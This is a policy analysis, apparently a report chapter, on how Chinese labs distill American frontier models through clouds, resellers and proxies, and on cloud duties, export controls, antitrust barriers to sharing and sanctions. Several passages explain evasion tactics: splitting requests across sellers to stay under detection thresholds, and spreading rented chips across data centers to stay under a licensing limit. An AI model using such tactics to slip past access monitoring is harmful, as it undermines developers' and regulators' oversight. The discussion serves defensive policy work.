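Labs can use cloud companies for distillation in two ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to frontier models, which a lab can use to collect a teacher model's answers. They and many smaller companies also rent out chips, which a lab can use to train the student model. A cloud company learns different things about its customers in each business, so a duty that works well in one may do nothing in the other. Washington has so far mostly tried to regulate the chips.

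### What a cloud sees when it sells a model

According to CNAS, a cloud provider that runs a model sees about as much as a developer does on its own API, while the model's developer may see little or nothing. Gemini on Google's cloud is an exception because Google is both the developer and the seller. All three big cloud providers sell Claude, and Microsoft and Amazon also sell OpenAI's GPT models.

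Cloud providers aren't always free to use the data they hold. The clearest example is Amazon's promise not to share prompts or answers with a model's developer, but Microsoft and Google also publish privacy commitments. According to CNAS, such commitments can limit how a cloud uses the data internally as well. Google Cloud has a zero-data-retention option for customers who don't want it to keep their prompts. A hospital has good reason to want that, but it means nobody can search those prompts later for signs of a distillation campaign. Even when a cloud keeps records, its security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each have only some of the relevant information.

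Privacy law is another obstacle. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers, with an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property". If a lab distills Claude through Amazon, Amazon is the provider, but the property at risk is mostly Anthropic's. CNAS considers it unsettled how the law applies to such disclosures.

The contracts between cloud providers and developers are complex and mostly private, and CNAS reports that they can leave the companies unsure which of them is responsible for preventing a distillation campaign. Some information evidently reaches developers, since Anthropic knew in February that the networks of false accounts were using cloud platforms as well as its own API.

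A cloud provider has less to lose from distillation than a developer does. If a lab spends $5 million on Claude through a provider that keeps a fifth of the price, closing the lab's accounts costs the provider $1 million in income, and most of the benefit goes to Anthropic. Providers also want to offer as many good models as possible. CNAS notes that the big three sell access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three of the labs accused of distilling American ones. Providers' investments in American developers, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, give them some reason to prevent distillation, but a much weaker one than Anthropic has.

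Developers can partly solve this problem without seeing any prompts. Anthropic's check on encrypted reasoning blocks already runs on all three clouds because it is part of the service Anthropic supplies. A developer could supply a distillation detector in the same way. The cloud provider would run it on its own machines and tell the developer only that, for example, an account identified by a code had sent 40,000 suspicious requests.

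### How splitting traffic hides a campaign

Even a cloud provider that monitors carefully sees only its own share of a campaign. A lab might send 900,000 requests in a month asking a model to grade its student model's work. If it splits them equally among the developer and two cloud providers, each seller sees 300,000. Suppose the sellers investigate a group of linked accounts only when it sends more than 500,000 similar requests a month, to avoid investigating the many insurers and retailers that send fewer. None of them will investigate the lab, even though its combined total is nearly twice the threshold.

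A threshold of 250,000 would catch this campaign, but it would also flag every honest business that sends between 250,000 and 500,000 similar requests. The lab could then get back under the threshold by adding a fourth seller and sending 225,000 requests through each.

When a reseller splits the requests for the lab, one American company, the reseller, may still see all 900,000. It could count them more easily than anyone else, without needing any competitor's data.

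When a lab itself splits its prompts among several sellers, the sellers have to share information to detect it. CNAS proposes a forum for developers, clouds and American resellers, based on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. Members would convert suspicious prompts into hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, and look for matches between companies. Because changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash, members would need a kind that gives similar texts similar codes, or they could hash only the part that stays the same, such as the grading instructions. Members would learn from a match that the same instructions were in use at more than one company, without seeing any customer's prompts. Companies are cautious about such exchanges, partly because of antitrust law.

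### What a cloud sees when it rents out chips

A company that rents out chips knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the customer is training, because the customer brings its own software and data, often encrypted, and the contract generally bars the company from looking at them. The company also can't identify distillation from how the chips are used, since training on a million of Claude's answers uses them in the same way as training on a million answers from paid experts.

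The amount of computing doesn't reveal distillation either, because training a model on another model's answers takes little of it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, one pass over 400 billion tokens (Lambert's upper estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February) takes 6 × 32 billion × 400 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²² operations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the job would take about 53,000 chip-hours, or three days on 750 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost a little over $100,000.

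Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on those 750 chips, and reinforcement learning would add more. Limits on rented chips can therefore slow a lab's overall work, but they do little to stop it from using answers it has already collected.

Rented chips became part of the dispute over Kimi K3. Stout reports that when Kratsios accused Moonshot on July 22 of distilling Fable, he also said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. He gave no public evidence for either claim.

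Even if the claim is true, it isn't clear that anyone broke the law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that until November US export controls did not bar data centers from giving Chinese customers remote access to chips they could not have imported. The arrangement may have been legal if a Thai company imported the servers lawfully and rented them to Moonshot, but it was illegal if somebody smuggled them or lied about their purpose. Commerce now takes a stricter view of some earlier deals of this kind, though *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the department's assertions about them "significant but contestable".

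### What Washington has tried to require

In January 2024, the Commerce Department made the first serious attempt to have cloud companies identify their customers. Its proposed rule would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, but not the sale of a model's answers. Commerce had not finalized it when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order on which the AI training reports were based.

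In January 2025, the outgoing administration's Commerce Department also published a new "red flag" to help American cloud providers notice when a customer might pass a model on improperly (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It concerned providers that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The guidance came with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licenses that Commerce announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

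Later proposals have mostly relied on export law. They have to overcome Commerce's position, taken in 2009 and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Wiley's lawyers describe a similar position on software, under which no export occurs if a foreign customer uses a program on an American server but can't download it and doesn't receive its code, a license key or controlled technology. Claude and GPT fit that description well, since customers get answers but not the weights.

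The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let Commerce require a license for remote access to items under US jurisdiction, as it does for shipping them abroad. The summary on Congress Docket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of such an item over the internet or another network from a different location. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

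The bill's supporters mainly have chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group close to FDD, describes the bill as closing a loophole that lets adversaries use chips they are barred from buying. CNAS reads it more broadly, as giving Commerce authority over model APIs too. The definition seems wide enough to include them, since a model is software and a foreign customer uses it over a network. But the bill wouldn't by itself restrict anyone's access to Claude. Commerce would still have to write a rule that applied to particular models or customers, and in November it deleted the entry for AI model weights from its list of controlled technology. The export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable in June suggest that the government has other ways to restrict a particular model, but honest customers around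 the world lost access to Fable too.

A lighter bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced it in June. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said companies need "legal clarity" before they report their own customers. The bill also addresses rented chips.

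Only one of these efforts has become binding, a Commerce rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for public comment until January 19. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if the exporter knows that the center will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such companies later also needs a license. Centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

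The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The 750-chip job described above would fall just below it. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one. A lab could apparently rent 700 chips from each of four unconnected centers without crossing it. Splitting the chips this way would make it awkward to train one large model but would work for several smaller jobs.

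The rule would cover an arrangement like the one Kratsios described if it was large enough. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the sender has to report them. The November rule largely addresses IAPS's complaint in the spring that the White House memo on distillation ignored chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

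But the rule is based on chips, and a lab doesn't need its own chips to collect Claude's answers through a cloud. The rule therefore leaves access to models roughly unchanged.

| Measure | Status | Rented chips | Sale of a model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's customer-identification proposal, 2024 | Not final when the administration changed in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | House passed it in January 2026; still in a Senate committee in August | Yes, once Commerce writes rules | Probably, if Commerce chooses |
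| Cloud Security Act | Two House members introduced it in June 2026 | Yes, through voluntary reports | Apparently not |
| Commerce's rule on remote access to chips | In force since November 19, 2026 | Yes, abroad and above a threshold | No |
| Model Theft Act | A House committee approved it in April 2026 | No | Indirectly, by identifying distillers and providers of false accounts |

### What the industry objects to

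Cloud companies object mainly to the work of screening customers. Industry groups have raised this concern about the Model Theft Act, although the bill puts no direct duty on clouds. If the government restricted trade with a Chinese lab, every American cloud would have to check that it wasn't serving the lab or one of its affiliates under another name. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) accepts that these concerns are legitimate and expects "meaningful" burdens for clouds, API intermediaries and platforms that deal with the labs. To ease them, it proposes wind-down periods for contracts and advance licenses for harmless dealings.

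The Remote Access Security Act would add to the paperwork. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a legal commentary, advises companies to expect closer investigation of foreign customers, identity checks and records of individual transactions. The Senate version would at least produce an estimate of the burden. According to PolicyRisk's *Remote Access Security Act*, it would have Commerce hold a roundtable with industry on privacy, costs and consistent licensing, and publish a report within a year.

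For rented chips, the objection seems weak. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that reaches the threshold in the November rule pays about $1.1 million a month. There can't be very many such customers, and a cloud provider could spend $50,000 investigating who owns each one, which is less than 5 percent of a single month's bill. Chip exporters have long had to ask similar questions about buyers.

Some of the questions will still be hard to answer. The rule exempts recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. Alibaba runs a large online store and the Qwen lab, so a data center that rents chips to Alibaba would have to find out whether it uses them for the store or the lab. Operators with several connected sites may also have to separate their Chinese customers from the rest, a step Morrison Foerster suggests they consider.

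The objection is much stronger for model access. If the exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba were as long as those in February, the answers would have cost about $18 million at list price, or $720 for each of the 25,000 accounts. No cloud provider can spend $50,000 investigating a $720 customer. It could check identities cheaply, but the gray market can also fake them cheaply. It would be better to require sellers of model access to look for coordinated behavior, which costs little per account once the software exists.

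### Duties that fit each business

If Congress wants to put a security duty on anyone, it would probably gain more by starting with cloud providers that sell models than with developers, who already have a strong motive to prevent distillation. Only the cloud providers can close a distiller's cloud account, and they already hold the data a detector needs, which lowers the cost of detection. They also have less financial reason than developers to look for distillation on their own. A sensible minimum would be to require them to run a detector and tell the affected developer about any suspected campaign, sharing account codes and usage counts instead of prompts.

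Contracts could achieve the same thing without a law, since a developer can refuse to sell through a cloud that won't do this. But Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power as well as sales, which weakens its negotiating position, and no contract between a developer and a cloud provider would account for harm to the public. A common rule would also keep distillers from moving to the least careful cloud.

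Cloud providers that rent out chips control access to them and can check large customers cheaply. They ignore the same public harm, but they can't tell distillation from ordinary training. Placing a duty on them makes sense if you think Chinese labs shouldn't have this computing power for any purpose. But it is a weak defense against distillation, because the final training on the American model's answers needs so few chips.

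The most useful fact about a disguised request is the name of the customer who sent it, and lawful resellers have that name. But they earn more when customers send more requests and, as CNAS observes, have no formal relationship with developers that would push them to act. OpenRouter offers a setting that sends requests only to models whose makers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on, so it won't stop a lab that wants to distill Claude.

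A modest rule would require resellers to attach a permanent code to each customer's requests. The code wouldn't reveal the customer's name, but it would let Anthropic see whether 300,000 requests from OpenRouter came from one customer or 3,000. The reseller would keep the name and check the identity of its heaviest users. Full checks on every customer would be harder for many resellers than for Amazon because they are small companies, and small banks have the same difficulty with such checks. Developers might not need a law to get the codes, because resellers have nothing to sell without access to the developers' models.

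Strict rules for resellers would push some users toward routing software they run themselves, such as LiteLLM. CNAS concludes that nobody can regulate such software, since anyone can set up another copy from the public code. The effect on detection would be mixed, because the intermediary's records would disappear but the user would need an account with each seller, which the seller could check.

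Duties imposed by American law mostly can't reach the proxy networks. CNAS scanned the internet for software many of them use and found it concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. Some of their traffic runs over the networks of Chinese state carriers. One operator, CloseAI, advertises itself as Asia's largest such platform for businesses and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. A requirement from Congress won't make such a company verify its customers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

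But a proxy that sells Claude in Shanghai has to buy it from Anthropic, a cloud provider or a reseller, usually through accounts in other people's names. Requiring those American sellers to check their customers can therefore raise the proxy's costs, though it can do little more than that without sanctions on the proxy's operators.

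## What can only governments do?

Anthropic can see that 300 accounts share a payment method, but only a government can subpoena the bank, intercept the account holders' messages or negotiate with Beijing. Governments can also change the laws that make American companies wary of warning one another, and pay for research that neither side of the dispute has much reason to publish.

### What the White House promised

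The Trump administration set out its plan on distillation in NSTM-4, a memo Michael Kratsios sent to federal agencies on April 23, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments: to tell American AI companies who is running distillation campaigns and how, to help the companies coordinate against them, to develop best practices with industry, and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. According to Sokhansanj, Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

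IAPS complains that Kratsios didn't connect distillation to controls on chip exports or to the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and didn't say how the government would hold anyone accountable. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) suggests a political reason for leaving out chips. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about three weeks after the memo, and a quarrel over chips could have upset the meeting. By November the administration was less cautious, and announced its rule on rented chips two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both men were expected to attend. The four commitments also don't include finding out how much distillation helps the labs that do it.

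In June, Trump ordered agencies to act on the promise to share information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, practice attacks on the companies' systems, help vetting staff, and research the companies can't do alone. The memorandum also makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection and requires the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

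The September advisory, which lists firms and methods, is the most visible result so far. It came four and a half months after NSTM-4. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began on April 22, the day before Kratsios signed the memo, and was over by June 5. Anthropic then told the Senate about it. Most of the information now public went from the companies to the government, though agencies may have been warning companies privately all along.

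The promise to warn developers wasn't new either. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had made foreign operations against the AI sector a top intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely warnings. Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's.

### Finding out who is behind the accounts

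A developer usually has evidence only about the accounts using its models. Anthropic can match the timing of requests to a lab's working day, or a prompt to a researcher's published interests, but it can't look inside the lab, as an intelligence agency sometimes can. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using an internal platform to switch between methods of access, which would be hard to learn from Anthropic's logs alone. In September, the agencies claimed that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which no company could easily establish either.

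But the agencies rarely show their evidence, and sanctions usually rest on records that outsiders can't see. A Just Security article that favors sanctions acknowledges that the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were distilled. It supports regular government reports, which the Model Theft Act would require, on the labs' methods and how much each lab depends on distillation.

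Such reports would help only if they distinguished what the government discovered from what companies told it. Suppose Anthropic gives the FBI a list of accounts it attributes to a lab, and the FBI names the lab in an advisory. Readers may think the two accusations are independent, although both rely on Anthropic's logs. The advisory also lists models that came out too late for the training it describes, which is another reason to separate the evidence. An agency could do this without revealing its sources, for example by marking each finding as "reported by a company", "confirmed independently" or both.

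### Why rivals hesitate to warn one another

Suppose OpenAI traces 400 accounts to one lab and wants to warn Anthropic. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally judge an exchange of information by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. A narrow security warning would probably pass, according to Just Security, but a company's lawyers would have to analyze each case.

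The lawyers have reason to worry about sharing a list of suspicious accounts. It is also a list of customers, and it may show what they buy and how much they spend, which rivals aren't supposed to discuss. And if OpenAI and Anthropic both ban the 400 accounts in the same week, the account holders could claim that the two companies had agreed to boycott them. Distillers are often building a competing model, so a joint ban can look like two dominant companies shutting out a newcomer.

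DeepSeek is unlikely to bring that case in an American court. But if OpenAI was wrong and the accounts belonged to a Texas startup, the startup might well sue, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers put the chance of such a lawsuit at 2 percent and its cost at $300 million. The warning would then have an expected cost of $6 million to OpenAI, while most of the benefit would go to Anthropic, so a cautious lawyer would tell OpenAI not to share the list.

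The companies can exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. But Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that they share little about distillation because they aren't sure what antitrust guidance allows. They do share some information, since Anthropic said in February that other companies had confirmed some of its attributions. But the uncertainty seems to have kept them from sharing it as quickly as the campaigns move, for example by passing on the signs of a new account network on the day someone finds it.

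### What the law already allows

Companies that defend ordinary computer networks had the same worry a decade ago. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The statement gave the agencies' view of the law, but it didn't bind courts or prevent private lawsuits.

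Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators", such as the network addresses an attacker uses, or by helping one another stop a cybersecurity threat. Before sharing indicators, they must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The act doesn't permit companies to organize boycotts or exchange prices or customer lists.

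Applied to distillation, these rules would probably work out roughly as follows.

| What one developer might tell another | Antitrust risk | Protection under the 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and software that a campaign uses | Low | Yes, if distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat |
| The wording of a prompt that keeps recurring | Low | Probably, on the same condition |
| Names and payment details of suspected accounts | Moderate | Unclear, because a long list starts to resemble a customer list |
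| What those accounts pay, or the discounts they get | High | No |
| An agreement that both companies will ban them | High | No |

The condition in the first two rows is a real obstacle. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. It excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Extracting a model's hidden reasoning fits the definition fairly well, because the developer keeps that information confidential. Asking a model a million ordinary questions fits badly, since the model gives the same sort of answer to anyone who pays. A campaign run through stolen or invented identities is somewhere in between, because it involves more than a breach of terms, but a lawyer would still have to argue that the false identities threatened the system's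 security.

If distillation did qualify, the act would also help cloud providers. It lets companies share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which would largely settle providers' doubts about whether the Stored Communications Act allows them to tell Anthropic about a customer.

The cyber information-sharing act may expire this month. Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act's protections through 2035. A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs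 the homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies can hardly set up a permanent system for sharing information with rivals under a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

Issuing new guidance would be quicker than passing a new law, and it may be the easiest commitment in NSTM-4 to keep. This spring the Law Reform Institute, where Just Security's author works, asked the Justice Department and the FTC for a statement on AI security like the one from 2014. In July, Sokhansanj still described such guidance as something the government could issue, and neither agency seems to have issued it since.

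### What a safe harbor would add

A safe harbor is a legal promise that specified conduct won't be punished. Just Security recommends that, after agencies issue guidance, Congress create a safe harbor for coordination on listed AI security risks, either in the Model Theft Act or in a renewal of the 2015 act. By listing distillation, Congress would settle whether it is a cybersecurity threat. A statute could also block private lawsuits, and it would survive a change of administration. However, a safe harbor in the 2015 act could expire with the rest of that act.

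IAPS more cautiously proposes that the government first investigate which legal barriers actually prevent sharing, then recommend changes that preserve competition and privacy. That seems sensible, because antitrust may not be the only reason companies don't share information. A company may also not want its rivals or investors to know that someone has been copying its best model for months.

If one developer wrongly flags a researcher, she can currently take her project to another. If developers shared lists of suspects and acted on them automatically, she could lose access to every leading American model at once. Congress could reduce this danger by giving legal protection to shared warnings but not to joint decisions to ban a user, so that each company had to check its own records before closing an account.

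The government could also collect the warnings itself. If a lab splits 900,000 requests among three sellers and each reports its 300,000 to a federal office, the office can add them up and alert all three without the rivals exchanging anything directly. The Model Theft Act would set up such a channel, voluntary and confidential, at the Commerce Department. IAPS points out that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass the reports to other agencies, so the NSA might never get to compare the companies' account data with intelligence that could identify who was behind the accounts.

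### Measuring how much distillation matters

Sokhansanj argues that the government should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before it adopts stronger measures. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center within NIST, could study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards transfer or disappear, whether existing open-weight models would serve a distiller just as well, and which kinds of access matter most.

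In one test, CAISI could take two copies of the same open-weight model, train one on answers from Claude or GPT, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference between them would be a fair estimate of what the American answers added. A third copy, trained on answers from a Chinese open-weight model, would show whether a lab could have got the same benefit legally. CAISI could then test all three on cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks, and count how often each refused.

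The experiment is affordable. A data set as large as the three campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure may have produced would cost about $10 million at list price, and a training pass over it would cost far less. Reinforcement learning would add to the cost, perhaps substantially. Even so, officials who put the losses at billions of dollars a year could justify spending tens of millions to check. Javaheri and colleagues, by comparison, could afford to test that combination of methods only on small models.

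The result would still be an estimate, because a lab that is better than CAISI at filtering data and at reinforcement learning could benefit more or less from the same answers. CAISI also isn't neutral, because its parent agency, NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, and the White House has already taken a position. Publishing the methods and scores would let outsiders check for bias. The developers would have to let CAISI train on their models' answers, and it would also be informative if a company that calls distillation a grave threat refused.

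CAISI can estimate what a lab could gain from a given amount of data, but only someone with access to the lab's records can find out how much it used. Intelligence agencies could supply that information.

Sokhansanj wouldn't delay information sharing until the results are available. He urges restraint on measures with larger side effects, such as new property rights in a model's answers.

### Diplomacy with Beijing and everyone else

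On April 24, the day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. It also sent Beijing a demarche, a formal diplomatic protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", Uren reports.

Other governments matter because much of the trade in accounts runs through their territory. For example, American agencies would need the Singaporean police to raid a proxy operator's office in Singapore. In Uren's account of the cable, diplomats raise "concerns", which is a modest start. It would be more useful to ask a particular government to act against particular people who sell accounts under false names. That request would also be easier to grant, because a government can object to forged identity papers without taking a view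 on distillation.

The talks with China have produced less. The Chinese regulators' vague offer in Chengdu to act against intellectual property theft is hard to use because American lawyers disagree about whether distillation is theft. Washington might do better to ask Beijing to act against the proxy networks' forged documents, though Beijing has little reason to help American companies keep Chinese customers out.

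Trump and Xi agreed in September to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear what would count as an incident, and he reports no outcome on distillation. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the summit left unresolved. Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

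Stopping distillation may rank low among the things Washington wants from Beijing. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that on the day of the September advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he believes that, he has little reason to make concessions to stop distillation.

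The record of earlier disputes isn't encouraging. Uren compares the commitments in NSTM-4 to the ineffective measures that Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He calls the new commitments reasonable and expects them to make some difference, but not to stop the labs. The best counterexample is a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, though the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Distillation would be harder to cover in such a deal because Beijing defends it as normal practice, which it never did with commercial hacking.

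### Who should pay for the government's help

Sharing warnings with AI companies costs the public little. An office of 40 analysts at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, and its warnings would also serve the public by helping to keep American models' capabilities out of weapons. The objection that taxpayers would be protecting private revenue is stronger for some of the other help in Trump's June memorandum, such as vetting staff and improving data center security. The memorandum compares its technical support to what the government gives defense contractors, but those contractors hold government secrets, while a frontier developer mostly protects a product it sells to the public.

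Public money makes more sense for intelligence, diplomacy and independent tests, which a developer can't buy, than for data center security. Better security guards against theft of a model's weights, which could be far more damaging than distillation, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for its own fences and background checks. If the government did provide ordinary security services, it could charge for them.

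Government help can also come with political conditions. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. If a developer quarreled with the government over how the military used its model, the warnings it received might therefore depend on a temporary waiver, even though foreign labs would want the model's answers as much as before.

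## Would export controls and sanctions work better?

Requiring Anthropic or Amazon to tighten security would make American models harder to access. Export controls and sanctions target the lab in Beijing or Hangzhou instead, by cutting off the chips, software or money it needs. The US government has had most of these powers for years. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have used its two main blacklists, the Entity List and blocking sanctions, against any lab for distillation.

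### What each tool would do to a distiller

Chip controls limit how much a lab can train. American companies need a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. In guidance on May 31, the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule extended the controls to large-scale rental of chips abroad. A lab with no American chips could still collect Claude's answers, but it would have trouble building a strong model to train on them.

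Export controls also don't keep all advanced chips out of China. In January, the Commerce Department set conditions for selling some of them there, according to the Federal Register. One condition caps a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the number it ships to customers in the United States. IAPS also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model inside China on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip.

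Nobody may supply controlled American goods, software or technology to foreign parties on the Entity List without a license, which the Commerce Department often refuses. Chinese labs already need a license for the best chips, so listing them would mainly cut them off from lesser American hardware and software. It wouldn't freeze their money or stop Americans from buying their products.

Z.AI, one of the six companies that the US agencies accused in September, was already on the Entity List. Commerce added the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Z.AI has kept releasing competitive models and, if the agencies are right, has also distilled American ones. Some of the alleged distillation may predate the listing, but the case still counts against the Entity List as a remedy.

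A listed company can also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, made the list's restrictions apply automatically to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended this "affiliates rule" about six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, Commerce generally has to list a subsidiary by name to restrict it.

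Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can freeze a foreign party's American property and bar Americans from dealing with it. The ban covers services as well as goods, and the Treasury automatically applies it to companies that are at least half owned by blocked parties. Foreign banks often drop sanctioned customers too, to keep their own access to dollars. Americans who deliberately violate the sanctions can go to prison for up to 20 years.

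The government could also restrict the teacher model, as it did in June, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable. While that restriction lasted, it would have stopped all distillation of Fable, along with all other customer use of the model.

### Does using a model through an API count as an export?

Under the Commerce Department's published positions on cloud computing and remotely used software, letting someone abroad use a model generally doesn't count as exporting it. Someone in Shanghai who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model.

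Commerce came closest to a different approach in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. That control didn't cover distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November chip rule removed it.

Export controls could still cover some model answers. If an answer contained controlled technical information, such as details of a missile part, sending it to China could be an export of that information. Most Entity List entries cover every item under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary software. A lawyer could therefore argue that when Claude writes a program for a listed lab, Anthropic exports software to it. Commerce doesn't appear to have adopted that reading, which would require a license for coding help but perhaps not for an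 essay.

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would probably leave it legal for an American company to sell Moonshot ordinary access to a model. Anthropic wouldn't anyway, because its terms exclude Chinese companies. A listing might persuade a less careful reseller to refuse as well, but it wouldn't help either company recognize a Moonshot engineer who signs up posing as a student in Ohio.

Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use. Export law can impose civil penalties even on a seller that didn't know it was breaking the rules. A license requirement would therefore work much like compulsory customer verification, and customers could similarly evade it with forged documents or by using someone else's face to pass identity checks. Developers and cloud providers would still have to prevent distillation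 themselves, even under a law classed as an export control.

### What the Model Theft Act would punish

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April, would give the government a procedure for identifying distillers and considering penalties. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorization in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying also has to meet at least one of three conditions:

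- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit training other models on the output.

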